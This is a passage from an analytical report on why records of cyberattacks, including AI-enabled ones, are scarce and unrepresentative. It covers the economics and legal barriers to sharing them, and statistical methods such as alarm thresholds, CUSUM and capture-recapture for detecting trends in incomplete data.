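The more recent *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) matched sources to whole attacks and found much higher coverage. It examined 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024. Leading security vendors had together published something relevant to 78% of them. A publication could count as relevant if it named the same attacker, malware family or vulnerability, even if it did not contain the same indicator.

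But the researchers included an attack only if at least one relevant public signal had appeared by the day it happened. This leaves out attacks without any public warning, so 78% is too high an estimate for attacks in general. The researchers also checked 12 vulnerability cases with no publicly reported harm. Sources in the KEV category, which included some other CISA advisories, had flagged four of the 12, compared with nine of the 54 attacks. A KEV listing is a good reason to install a patch, but in this sample it did not distinguish flaws that led to serious attacks from those that did not.

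### What the records leave out

The most important omission is the order of an attacker's actions. A file fingerprint is easy to share, but *Sharing Is Caring* (Jesus, Bains and Chang) notes that a tactic with several steps is much harder to capture, and that analysts still publish much threat intelligence as long prose reports. Some formats can describe a sequence of techniques, including Attack Flow, from a research centre that MITRE runs, but Attack Flow's public collection of examples is small.

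Shared data on how quickly attackers work is nearly as scarce. The dates in KEV and in indicator feeds show when someone listed an item, not how long an attacker took to move from one machine to another. CrowdStrike's breakout times and Unit 42's times to data theft come from case files that outsiders can't examine.

The datasets also lack usable records of failed attempts. KEV accepts failed attempts as evidence but does not count them, and incident databases mostly contain successful attacks. Analysts therefore can't calculate harm per attempt, which Mengesha and colleagues needed for their study of financial firms.

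The contributors also change from year to year. Li and colleagues could compare 43 address feeds between 2016 and 2018. The daily number of new addresses rose substantially in 21 and fell substantially in 15, and one feed grew more than tenfold. Someone who added up the indicators could have mistaken a change in one supplier for a change in attackers' behaviour.

None of the main attack datasets consistently records whether attackers used AI and how strong the evidence is. ATT&CK includes AI-enabled techniques, but its entries don't count the attacks that used them.

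Some private collections have much of this detail. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 session logs from people using an AI hacking framework over 14 months. It classifies about a fifth of the material as showing an attacker's intent. The logs preserve the course of each session, which shows that AI-assisted hacking can be recorded step by step on a large scale. However, they come from a single tool, whose users include legitimate testers, so they are not a sample of real attacks. Alias Robotics, the company behind the dataset, releases it only to partners and selected customers.

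### The objection that defenders already have too much data

Many security teams would say they need less threat data. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites research showing that defenders use 7.7 providers on average and that the volume of indicators produces an overwhelming number of false alarms. Some of the indicators are also wrong. Li and colleagues found feeds that listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, so a company that blocked every address on those feeds would have cut its own staff off from these services.

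AI is adding to the volume of purported exploits published online. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Fake exploits written by AI had become common for prominent flaws. The most common reason the researchers rejected a GitHub entry was that it contained no exploit code.

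The 14 professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed had adapted to this surplus by favoring small, well-chosen feeds that saved analysts' time, and they worried little about what those feeds missed. This is sensible for a team that has to answer every alarm, but it is a serious problem for measuring trends, because a vendor that pleases its customers by sending fewer indicators may record a smaller and less representative share of attacks.

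The objection is right about indicators, but detecting a trend requires far fewer records, of a different kind. If the share of intrusions that reach data theft within an hour rose from 20% to 30% in a year, about 300 comparable cases from each year would be enough to distinguish that rise from chance, provided that investigators selected and timed the cases in the same way. The two vendors in Bouwman's study supplied 420,173 indicators over six years, but sorting them would not produce such cases, because an address or a fingerprint does not include the order of events or the outcome.

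Good case records take more work to produce than a list of addresses, which a program can export in seconds. An investigator has to reconstruct the sequence of events, check the times and judge the evidence of AI use, often while the next victim is waiting for help.

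## Why defenders keep their records to themselves

An organization that writes up an intrusion for others to use gets little of the benefit. Suppose a hospital spends $20,000 of staff time on such a record, and the record saves each of 50 other hospitals $1,000. The hospitals as a group gain $30,000, but the one that did the work loses $20,000. Each hospital would do best to read the others' records and write none, which economists call free-riding, but if they all do this there will be no records to read.

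### Holding back when sharing costs nothing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that firms may hold back even if sharing itself is free. In their model, each of two firms chooses how much to spend on security (*x*) and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to pass on (*θ*). Firm 1 tries to minimise its expected cost:

*P*(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂) × *L* + *x*₁

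*P* is the probability of a breach, which falls as the firm itself spends more and as the other firm shares more. *L* is the loss if a breach happens.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $100,000 if it were alone. The table shows what one firm spends after both have adjusted. The firm is equally secure in all four cases.

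| | Other firm shares nothing | Other firm shares half |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares nothing | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| This firm shares half | $100,000 | $66,667 |

If two firms each share half of their security information, each cuts its costs by a third. But a firm whose partner shares half saves more by sharing nothing, because sharing would let the partner spend less on security and leave it with less knowledge to give back. Gordon and colleagues proved that if firms choose freely, the only stable outcome is that neither shares, although enforced sharing would lower costs for both.

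Sharing doesn't always make firms safer. In one numerical example, a firm that receives shared knowledge cuts its own security spending so far that its risk of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk.

Gordon and colleagues suggested that a sharing organisation could charge each member for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then have a reason to care about everyone's security. But to set the subsidy, the organisation would need to know every member's potential losses and chance of a breach, which firms are reluctant to reveal.

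### When sharing pays

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Their two firms sell competing products and set prices after deciding how much to share. Leaks of shared information can drive customers away, but customers who know that the firms cooperate on security may trust both more and buy more. If this gain outweighs the risk of leaks when the firms share only a little, they voluntarily share some information, though never all of it. If cooperation reduces demand, they share nothing.

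Larger firms share more in this model because the extra trust applies to more sales. Firms with similar products also share more. When one firm shares, demand for its rival's product rises, so the rival can charge more, which eases a price war that would hurt both. A firm that commits to sharing before its rival joins leads the rival to share more. The incentive to share weakens if security costs grow with sales, because shared knowledge then lowers the rival's costs and lets it cut prices.

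These results are theoretical and depend on customers noticing whether a firm shares its data. A company choosing a security product might ask whether the vendor shares what it learns, but few patients know whether their hospital contributes case records. AI developers are large and sell similar products, so they should have more reason to share than most firms, provided their business customers reward it.

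### Commercial value and reputation

Security firms sell intelligence, and a feed that costs a customer hundreds of thousands of dollars a year is worth much less once anyone can download it. This helps explain why vendors' licences forbid customers to pass the data on. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. According to Jesus and colleagues, organisations willingly share simple indicators such as file fingerprints, but are less willing to share complex defensive knowledge that could help a competitor. A full case record reveals much more about how a firm finds attackers than a fingerprint does.

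These sales also pay for investigations. A rule that made vendors publish everything could leave the public with fewer records, because vendors would have less reason to produce them.

Victims mostly worry about their reputation. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a 2002 report in which IT executives were more concerned about losing customers' confidence than about the direct cost of a breach. Jesus and colleagues point out that a record that reveals weak security could also raise the victim's insurance premium. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) says that data holders in general face immediate risks from sharing, while the benefits are uncertain or go to someone else.

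Sharing records through an intermediary doesn't remove the risk of leaks. In January 2003 Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to potential competitors. In another case Gal-Or and Ghose describe, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

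### The report that nobody writes

After a breach, customers may sue, and in US courts they can demand relevant documents, including the investigators' report. A report that describes a server the company failed to patch helps their case. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* warns that an unprotected report can become "a roadmap for plaintiffs".

US law offers two kinds of protection. Attorney-client privilege covers communications with consultants whom a lawyer hires to help give legal advice. Work-product immunity covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The victim's lawyer usually arranges the investigation and controls who learns the results, to have the best chance of using these protections.

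*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers in the main part of the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because the report would have to "document all the screw ups".

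Investigating breaches without producing a written report became more common after two US court cases in 2020, involving Capital One and Rutter's, made lawyers doubt that they could keep such reports confidential. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that fewer than 25% did afterwards. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* notes that some courts are still sceptical of claims that these reports are privileged.

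Lawyers also shape the reports that investigators do write. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper based on the same interviews, describes a long argument over whether a report could state that "the server was vulnerable". Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the victim had strong defences, so the reports that exist probably understate how often attackers get in through basic failings.

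Little of this information reaches anyone who could combine it. One of the largest US cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims, and a regulator told researchers that it had mostly stopped asking for these reports. The habits of a few law firms also affect a large share of cases. Woods and colleagues found that four firms held 38% of the places on cyber insurers' lists of law firms.

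Interviews cannot establish how common a practice is, and the people interviewed disagreed about the harm. Some lawyers commission reports to show regulators that the client took the breach seriously, and many pass on recommendations orally. Oral recommendations may be enough for a victim to repair its systems, but they leave analysts no record to compare with other cases. The problem is worst in the United States. Woods told The Stack that the practice is much less common in the UK, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. The problem also arises in Australia, where plaintiffs in a class action over the 2022 breach at the health insurer Medibank sought forensic reports by Deloitte and other firms.

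Congress designed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly to let firms share some material without losing legal privilege, but the law doesn't help if nobody wrote a report. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers could ask for written findings in minor incidents. Few incidents lead to lawsuits, so the legal risk would often be small.

### Privacy, competition and official secrets

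Attack records often contain employees' names, email addresses and details of internal networks. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners who produce threat intelligence at five organisations, and 17 named the exposure of private information as a problem. Analysts can make a record useless by removing too much of this information, but if they remove too little, the organisation may be liable under privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

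Software struggles to decide what to remove from an incident report because a victim's server name, which should be removed, looks much like an attacker's, which should stay. Vasan and colleagues tested three recent AI models on incident reports containing planted identifiers. When told to put privacy first, the models found nearly every planted identifier, but they did not judge which details kept a report useful, so an analyst still had to check their work.

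Jesus and colleagues argue that fears about confidentiality are exaggerated. They reviewed about a million events that organisations had shared through MISP, a popular open platform, and found that only about 0.1% of the information was potentially confidential. This is good evidence that sharing can be safe, but weaker evidence about the case files organisations keep, because contributors had probably removed sensitive details or withheld the most sensitive cases.

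Competition law is another worry, since rivals who meet to discuss security could also agree on prices. Gal-Or and Ghose warned that such collusion would reduce the public benefit of sharing, and called for laws that allow cooperation on security but not on prices. Attack records rarely contain anything about prices, but a cautious lawyer may still advise a firm not to share them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists antitrust concerns among the legal barriers to sharing between AI developers. A joint list of banned users could be legally riskier than a list of malicious network addresses, because it might look like an agreement among rivals to refuse certain customers.

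Governments classify much of what they know about attackers because the information can reveal how they obtained it. If an agency published a foreign group's plans, for example, the group might realise that the agency had access to its computers. Gekker and colleagues note that AI companies without suitably vetted staff cannot receive classified threat intelligence. Even people with clearance can't publish trends based on it. This may be one reason the Five Eyes agencies gave no figures in their June 2026 statement on AI.

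### What attackers can learn

Attackers can also read open intelligence platforms, and may learn which of their tools defenders recognise or which organisations have weak security. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) lists the danger of trusting a malicious partner as one of the drawbacks of sharing intelligence, even between allies.

AI probably makes this problem worse. When a defender publishes a file fingerprint, a group that can quickly rebuild its malware, like the Russian one in Anthropic's September 2026 report, loses little and learns that its disguise failed.

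AI developers are also cautious about sharing records because users' conversations may contain private documents or a company's source code. If an attacker used a stolen account, releasing the account's full record would also expose its real owner. According to Gekker and colleagues, customers in regulated industries often want assurance that the developer's own staff cannot read their data. Developers are responding with confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data even while a model processes it. But if nobody at the company can read a conversation, its investigators can't study how an attacker used the model in that conversation or share the details.

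Publishing misuse methods is also dangerous. A prompt that got a model to help with an attack is useful evidence, but attackers can reuse it. Even if the developer blocks the exact wording, a variant may still work, perhaps on a competitor's model. This is a good reason to leave such prompts out of public reports, but a weaker reason to withhold them from other developers' security teams. Gekker and colleagues write that when one organisation discovers a failure or attack, others often do not learn of it until it happens again.

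### What STIX and TAXII do and don't solve

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for writing threat intelligence so that software can read it. It has separate entries for things like indicators, malware and techniques, and can record how they are related. TAXII is a standard way of sending this information between organisations. With both in place, a bank's security software can import another bank's indicators without anyone retyping them.

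Many organisations don't use the standard formats for sharing threat intelligence, or use them alongside other formats. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) attributes this to the complexity of the standards. MISP developed its own format. Of the 18 practitioners surveyed by Vasan and colleagues, 7 had trouble translating intelligence into the formats that different channels require. A standard format also doesn't guarantee new information. *Proactively Detecting Threats* cites an analysis of about six million STIX entries, in which 38% were substantially redundant even when they came from a single provider.

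More seriously, a valid STIX file can contain a single indicator without any account of how the attacker used it. Often that context is missing before anyone creates the file. Of the 18 practitioners, 17 worked from sandbox reports, which record what a suspicious file does when an analyst runs it on an isolated machine. These reports can show what malware can do, but not how long an intruder took to reach a database. Only nine practitioners collected logs from live networks while investigating incidents.

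Redaction removes context. An analyst who deletes every machine name also deletes the evidence that the attacker moved from one machine to another. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "server A", preserves the sequence but takes more care.

Gekker and colleagues recommend extending STIX and MITRE's ATT&CK to cover threats specific to AI systems, such as attacks on a model's training process. A standard field for recording the attacker's own use of AI, and the strength of the evidence for it, would be more useful for measuring uplift.

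### If the law were perfect

Clear legal protection would probably bring back many written reports, and good guidance on privacy and competition would reassure cautious lawyers. Neither would end free-riding. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, firms share nothing even though there are no regulators or legal penalties for sharing. Vendors would still want to sell their intelligence, victims would still fear losing customers, and attackers would still read whatever defenders published. Somebody would also have to pay for reconstructing each case.

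Jesus and colleagues concluded that misconceptions, especially about confidentiality, are the main barrier to open sharing, followed by market problems that no single organisation can fix. The National Academies experts also consider better sharing necessary, and expect that improving cybersecurity more broadly will require new incentives and coordination.

### What makes sharing groups work

Banking is the usual example of successful intelligence sharing. Banks exchange intelligence in invitation-only networks, where members know who will receive it. The industry also fits the conditions in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, since large banks sell similar products and depend on customers' trust. Jesus and colleagues found research suggesting that members don't need deep trust in one another, as long as the group keeps information confidential. Members are also more willing to contribute when they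 see others doing so.

Gekker and colleagues favour an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI security. An ISAC lets organisations in one sector exchange threat information. They believe ISACs in finance, energy and health care have worked because each combines clear rules, a reporting system and contact with government in one lasting institution. This is expert judgement, and older evidence is more mixed. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a review of five early ISACs that found uneven progress. They also report that membership of InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private organisations, grew from 277 in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003, but the count doesn't show how many members contributed anything.

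A group can discourage free-riding by making access depend on contributions. In the hospital example, if each of the 50 other hospitals publishes a record worth $1,000 to each reader, access to all of them is worth $50,000. A hospital that would otherwise lose this access has good reason to spend $20,000 on a record of its own. Members can satisfy such a rule with contributions that take little effort, such as old network addresses, so the group also needs a standard for what counts.

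### When secrecy is justified

Publishing some details, such as an unpatched flaw or a detection method that attackers haven't noticed, would do more harm than good. A victim of extortion may also have good personal reasons to stay anonymous. Keeping such things secret is usually sensible for a security team whose only job is to protect its own network.

But analysts can often measure a trend without the details that most need protection.

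| Detail | Reason to withhold it | What an analyst could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's name | Lawsuits, lost customers | Sector and approximate size |
| Detection method | Attackers would avoid it | Time from entry to discovery |
| Working prompt or exploit | Other attackers could copy it | The step it helped with and whether it succeeded |
| Intelligence source | Attackers would cut it off | A rating of how strong the evidence is |

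Many secrets also lose their value over time. A detection rule is useful only until the attacker changes tools, and Gekker and colleagues expect some AI vulnerabilities to become irrelevant within months. A developer could therefore release more about a case once the danger has passed, though a long delay would make the record less useful for early warning.

A shared record can reveal who was attacked even after names are removed. If only one water company in a region suffered an attack in March, local news reports may identify it. Using broader categories reduces this risk, as does calculating joint statistics without revealing each organisation's records. A harder problem is that an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a record to protect its defences or to hide an unpatched server.

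## How missing records delay or distort a warning

An analyst with fewer records needs longer to tell a real rise in attacks from chance. The warning may also be wrong if the records are unrepresentative or if the way they are selected changes over time. Simple statistical models show how large these effects can be. The attack figures in the worked examples are illustrative, and results from real data appear with the name of the study.

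### How many records an alarm needs

Let λ be the average number of attacks per month and *p* the observation rate, the share of attacks that a dataset records. The dataset gains an average of λ*p* records per month. If attacks happen independently, the monthly count of records roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation, the typical size of its random swings, is about √(λ*p*).

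Suppose attacks rise by a proportion *g*, so that *g* = 0.5 means a 50% rise. The average count grows by *g*λ*p*. Under a common rule of thumb, the rise stands out if it is at least three standard deviations:

*g*λ*p* ≥ 3√(λ*p*), which is the same as λ*p* ≥ 9/*g*²

A dataset needs a baseline of 36 recorded attacks a month for a 50% rise to stand out. A doubling requires a baseline of only 9, but a 20% rise requires 225.

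The table shows this for a rise from 200 attacks a month to 300. One security firm records 5% of the attacks, and a pool of several organisations records 40%. Each issues a warning when its monthly count is at least three standard deviations above its average before the rise.

| | One firm (5%) | Pool (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average count before the rise | 10 | 80 |
| Average count after the rise | 15 | 120 |
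| Alarm level | 20 | 107 |
| Average time to the alarm | 8.0 months | 1.1 months |
| False alarms if nothing changes | 0.35% of months (once in 24 years) | 0.23% of months (once in 36 years) |

The firm is slow to raise an alarm because its new monthly average of 15 is still below its alarm level of 20, which it reaches by chance in only about one month in eight. It has a one-in-five chance of going a whole year without an alarm. On average, attackers have carried out about 800 extra attacks by the time the firm raises an alarm, compared with 110 for the pool.

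If the firm lowered its alarm level to 17, it would detect the rise in three months on average but have a false alarm about every three years. The lower level makes sense if an alarm only prompts staff to look more closely, but less sense if it triggers emergency repairs across a government. *Using statistical methods and genotyping to detect tuberculosis outbreaks* describes a method tuned to give one false alarm every 100 months on average. An agency that watches more counts will also have more false alarms. If it tracked 50 sectors separately, each at the firm's original alarm level, it would have about two false alarms a year.

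### Adding up small excesses

An alarm that checks each month separately misses a run of counts that are all somewhat high. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up the excesses across months. *Cluster Detection Mechanisms for Syndromic Surveillance Systems* reports that factories have used CUSUM to monitor production since the 1950s, and that it was the most common method of its type among the disease-surveillance systems reviewed.

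Each month the analyst updates a running total *S*:

new *S* = old *S* + *x* − *k*, or zero if the result is negative

Here *x* is the month's count and *k* is an allowance set between the normal average and the raised average the analyst wants to detect. The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a chosen level, *h*. For the firm that normally records 10 attacks a month, *k* = 12 and *h* = 12 work well. The next table shows one possible run of counts after the rise.

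| Month | Count (*x*) | Count minus 12 | Running total (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 16 (alarm) |

No single month reached 20, so the simple alarm would not have gone off. On average, this CUSUM detects the rise in a little under five months instead of eight, and gives a false alarm only about once in 28 years. It helps the pool much less, because the pool's simple alarm already detects the rise in about a month. CUSUM makes better use of a small dataset, but the firm using it still takes four times as long as the pool.

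These figures assume that the analyst knows the normal average and that it stays constant. Health agencies have found that results depend heavily on this assumption. An early test on US *Salmonella* reports from 1993, described in *Using Laboratory-Based Surveillance Data for Prevention* (1997), compared CUSUM alarms with known outbreaks. CUSUM detected every outbreak in some states but missed the only outbreak in another. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 methods on simulated weekly case counts. Four versions of CUSUM detected 77% to 84% of outbreaks but raised false alarms in 40% to 44% of weeks without an outbreak. A more cautious regression method raised false alarms in only 1% of such weeks but missed more than half of the outbreaks. Bédubourg and Le Strat judged none of the methods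 good enough for a large surveillance system.

The CUSUM results come from the software's default settings, so they mainly show the risk of using the method without tuning it. Tuning is hard when the normal level keeps changing. Bédubourg and Le Strat found that false alarms were 2.75 times as frequent in data with a rising trend. If the firm's average grew steadily by 2% a month, it would pass 12 after about nine months, and the running total would then tend to climb even without a sudden change.

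An analyst can raise the allowance to match the earlier trend, but has to estimate that trend from past data. *Methodological challenges to multivariate syndromic surveillance*, a study of Swiss animal health data, notes that these data should contain no outbreaks. Attack records have no period that is clearly free of surges. If an analyst treats last year's surge as part of the normal trend, a second surge of the same size may not trigger an alarm.

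### More attacks or more reporting

A count depends only on the product λ*p*. The pool's monthly count would rise from 80 to 120 if attacks rose from 200 to 300, or if attacks stayed at 200 and the observation rate rose from 40% to 60%. No test on the counts alone can tell these two cases apart. A real rise in attacks could also go unnoticed, because the count would hardly change if attacks rose to 300 while the observation rate fell to 27%.

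Small improvements in reporting can produce a large false trend. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that an AI incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's role, make a record and report it, and then the report has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If 70% of cases pass each step, the database contains 0.7⁶, or about 12%, of all cases. If the rate at each step rises to 75%, the database contains about 18%, and the number of records grows by half even though the number of attacks is unchanged.

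Late records distort the newest months most. If half of the pool's records arrive more than a month after the attack, the first count after the rise will be about 60. That is below the old average of 80, so the rise will look like a fall. Analysts can avoid this by comparing counts taken equally long after each month. The first count in a normal month would have been 40, so 60 is a 50% rise.

The share of attacks and frauds that gets recorded varies widely. In June 2021 the operators of Avaddon, a type of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays), gave journalists 2,934 decryption keys, reportedly one for each victim. Curated Intel's *The Difficulties and Dubiousness of Darkweb Data Leaks Sites* (2022) notes that the group had named only 182 victims, about 6%, on its public website. The true rate may be higher, because a gang might create several keys for one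 victim, as Shostack + Associates' *Lockbit, a study in public health* suggests about another group. Gangs mostly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so a count from such sites can rise simply because fewer victims are paying. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 cited by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims in the United States complain to an official body or a Better Business Bureau.

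Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026), in *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, try to separate crime from detection statistically. Their model needs an outside factor that affects one but not the other. For example, a police campaign that encourages companies to report might change the probability that a crime is recorded (*p*) without changing the crime rate (λ). In preliminary results for the Swiss canton of St Gallen, companies reported cybercrime at a rate of 0.03% a month, while the model estimated the true rate at 9.8% to 17.9%. For the canton of Zug, the reported rate was 0.01% and the estimate was 2.4% to 10.8%. Both estimates imply that more than 99% of cases go unrecorded, but the wide range for Zug shows how much the result depends on which outside factor is used.

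Even with a rough estimate of the observation rate, *p*, a trend can remain very uncertain. Suppose the pool's count rises by 50%, and analysts know *p* for each year only to within a factor of 1.5 either way. By Mengesha and colleagues' method, if the errors in the two years are independent, the true change could be anything from a 15% fall to a 166% rise. A larger dataset would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from *p* rather than from chance. The range narrows only if the same organisations contribute in the same way each year.

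Missing records can also distort measures of speed. In *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, Moore and Clayton (2010) studied companies that banks pay to remove fake websites. The companies did not share their lists of sites. Sites that a company knew about and had been hired to remove lasted 13 hours on average. Sites that the responsible company had missed but a competitor had found lasted 112 hours on average. A company looking only at its own records would therefore have underestimated how long fake sites last. A security firm's average time to data theft could similarly be too short if the firm seldom sees slow intrusions.

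### What wrong labels do

To track AI-enabled attacks, defenders also have to label each intrusion correctly. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 intrusions a year, and attackers used AI in 10% of them. Defenders recognise 30% of the AI-enabled intrusions and wrongly label 5% of the others as AI-enabled. The next year, the share involving AI doubles to 20%.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
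| Intrusions that used AI | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled (30%) | 30 | 60 |
| Other intrusions | 900 | 800 |
| Wrongly labelled (5%) | 45 | 40 |
| All cases labelled as AI-enabled | 75 | 100 |

AI use has doubled, but the number of labelled cases has risen by only 33%. With perfect labels, the count would have risen from 100 to 200, an increase of ten standard deviations. The recorded rise from 75 to 100 is only 2.9 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold of three. Most of the cases labelled in the first year did not involve AI, so studying them would also give a misleading picture of how attackers use it.

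The labelled total would also reach 100 if AI use had stayed at 10% but the share of cases that defenders recognised had risen from 30% to 55%.

If analysts knew the two error rates, they could correct for them. Let *s* be the share of AI-enabled intrusions that defenders recognise and *f* the share of other intrusions that they wrongly label:

true share = (labelled share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the first year this gives (0.075 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.10, the correct answer. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the analyst believes *f* is 6% when it is really 5%, the estimate drops from 10% to about 6%.

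Epidemiologists can identify *Salmonella* in a sample with a laboratory test, but no such test exists for AI use in an intrusion. The nearest equivalent is a set of cases with firm evidence of AI use, such as those where investigators found the attacker's own files or an AI developer could match the intrusion to its records. Comparing defenders' labels with these cases would give an estimate of *s* that is probably too high, because attackers who leave their files exposed are easier to recognise. Estimating *f* requires cases where the attacker certainly did not use AI, which are even harder to find.

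### Estimating the attacks nobody recorded

The comparison with outside tips that would give an AI developer its detection rate also works for two incomplete lists of attacks. Suppose one firm records 60 attacks, another records 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The second firm recorded 10 of the first firm's 60, or one in six. If it records one in six of all attacks, its 50 imply a total of about 300. The general formula, for lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ attacks that share *m*, is:

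estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Together the lists contain 100 different attacks, so the firms have missed about 200 and their joint observation rate is about a third. The estimate relies on only ten shared attacks, so chance alone could make it about 150 too high or too low. The method is called capture-recapture, and *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) traces it to estimates of the number of fish in closed reservoirs.

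*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out four assumptions behind estimating a population's size from several lists: the population stays the same, every member has the same chance of being on a given list, the lists are independent, and matching between the lists is free of errors. Attack data can violate all four.

Matching records is the most practical obstacle. Without a shared identifier, such as the victim's name or a common case number, an analyst cannot count *m*. If the analyst finds only 5 of the 10 real matches, the estimate doubles to 600. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* warns that its cautious matching rules may have inflated its estimate of unreported cases in this way. Removing victims' names to protect them therefore makes the estimate less reliable, unless all contributors replace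 the same victim's name with the same code.

Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 600 attacks, of which 100 are conspicuous. The first firm records 40 conspicuous attacks and 20 quiet ones, and the second records 30 and 20. Even if the firms work independently, their lists will share about 12 conspicuous attacks and one quiet one. The lists again have 60 and 50 entries but now share 13, so the formula gives about 230 attacks, well under half the true number. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* states the general rule that the estimate is too low when being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, and too high when it makes this less likely. It recommends using at least three lists so that analysts can check for such links.

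### An estimate for Dutch ransomware

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. It matched cases by company name, size and date across three lists: police reports, the cases of a leading incident-response firm, and victims named on ransomware groups' websites. It estimated 138 attacks on large companies (more than 250 employees) and 219 on medium-sized ones (51 to 250). These totals agreed closely with a national survey, which is good evidence that the method can work for cybercrime.

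According to the study's summary, victims reported 41.4% and 40.2% of these attacks to the police. Based on the study's counts, these seem to be the shares that appeared on at least one of the three lists, while the police seem to have had about 35% and 34%. The incident-response firm alone had 8% and 10%. The pooled lists thus covered far more attacks than the firm's list alone, a difference similar to the one in the first example.

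But the three lists together contained only 145 attacks on large and medium-sized companies in four years, or about three a month. At that rate, it takes a year to collect the 36 records needed to detect a 50% rise. To detect one sooner, a single country of this size would need to add other kinds of attack or combine its data with other countries'.

The method produced an estimate of 2,373 attacks on small companies, which the researchers judged unreliable. Only 12 of the 332 recorded attacks on these companies appeared on more than one list, so a few more or fewer matches would have changed the estimate greatly.

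Three lists are not always enough either. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) used records of drug treatment, arrests and probation to estimate the number of people in England with a serious drug problem. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model led to the highest estimate, which experts considered impossible. The researchers attributed the problem to courts and police referring people to treatment, which puts the same person on two lists for a reason unrelated to the size of the population.

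Referrals are common in cybersecurity too. When Anthropic notified organisations about the 2025 espionage campaign, some may have called an incident-response firm. Those cases would then appear on both Anthropic's list and the firm's because of the call. Analysts could exclude referred cases before counting the overlap if each record included how its owner learned of the attack, but few shared records do.

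### Clustered campaigns

The Poisson model assumes that attacks are unconnected, but one group often attacks many victims at once. If each campaign has *c* victims and the dataset records each victim with probability *p*, the variance of the count (the square of its standard deviation) is 1 + (*c* − 1)*p* times the Poisson variance. The number of records needed grows by the same factor.

For the pool with *p* = 0.4, campaigns of ten victims multiply the variance of the monthly count by 4.6. The pool would then need a baseline of about 166 recorded attacks a month for a 50% rise to stand out, but it has only 80. If it kept its alarm threshold at 107 attacks a month, it would have a false alarm about once a year instead of once in 36 years.

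Counting campaigns instead of victims would help, if analysts could agree on what belongs to one campaign. Moore and Clayton attributed two-thirds of all phishing to a single gang, but were unsure whether it was one gang or several that shared equipment and copied each other. The share of activity observed also depends on what is counted. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two lists of phishing sites over 80 days and estimated that the lists captured about 40% of the scams but 80% of the blocks of network addresses involved.

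### Attackers who adapt

Disease surveillance offers little guidance on opponents who respond to being measured. When spam filters began blocking known web addresses, organised phishing gangs gave every message its own address. Moore and Clayton concluded that counting addresses had become meaningless, because the number reflected what the gangs believed about filters rather than how much phishing they did.

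The same could happen with labels for AI use. Suppose that in the second year of the labelling example, attackers also learn to remove the telltale comments from AI-written code, so that defenders recognise only 15% of AI-enabled intrusions. There would then be 30 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, and the total would fall from 75 to 70 even though AI use had doubled.

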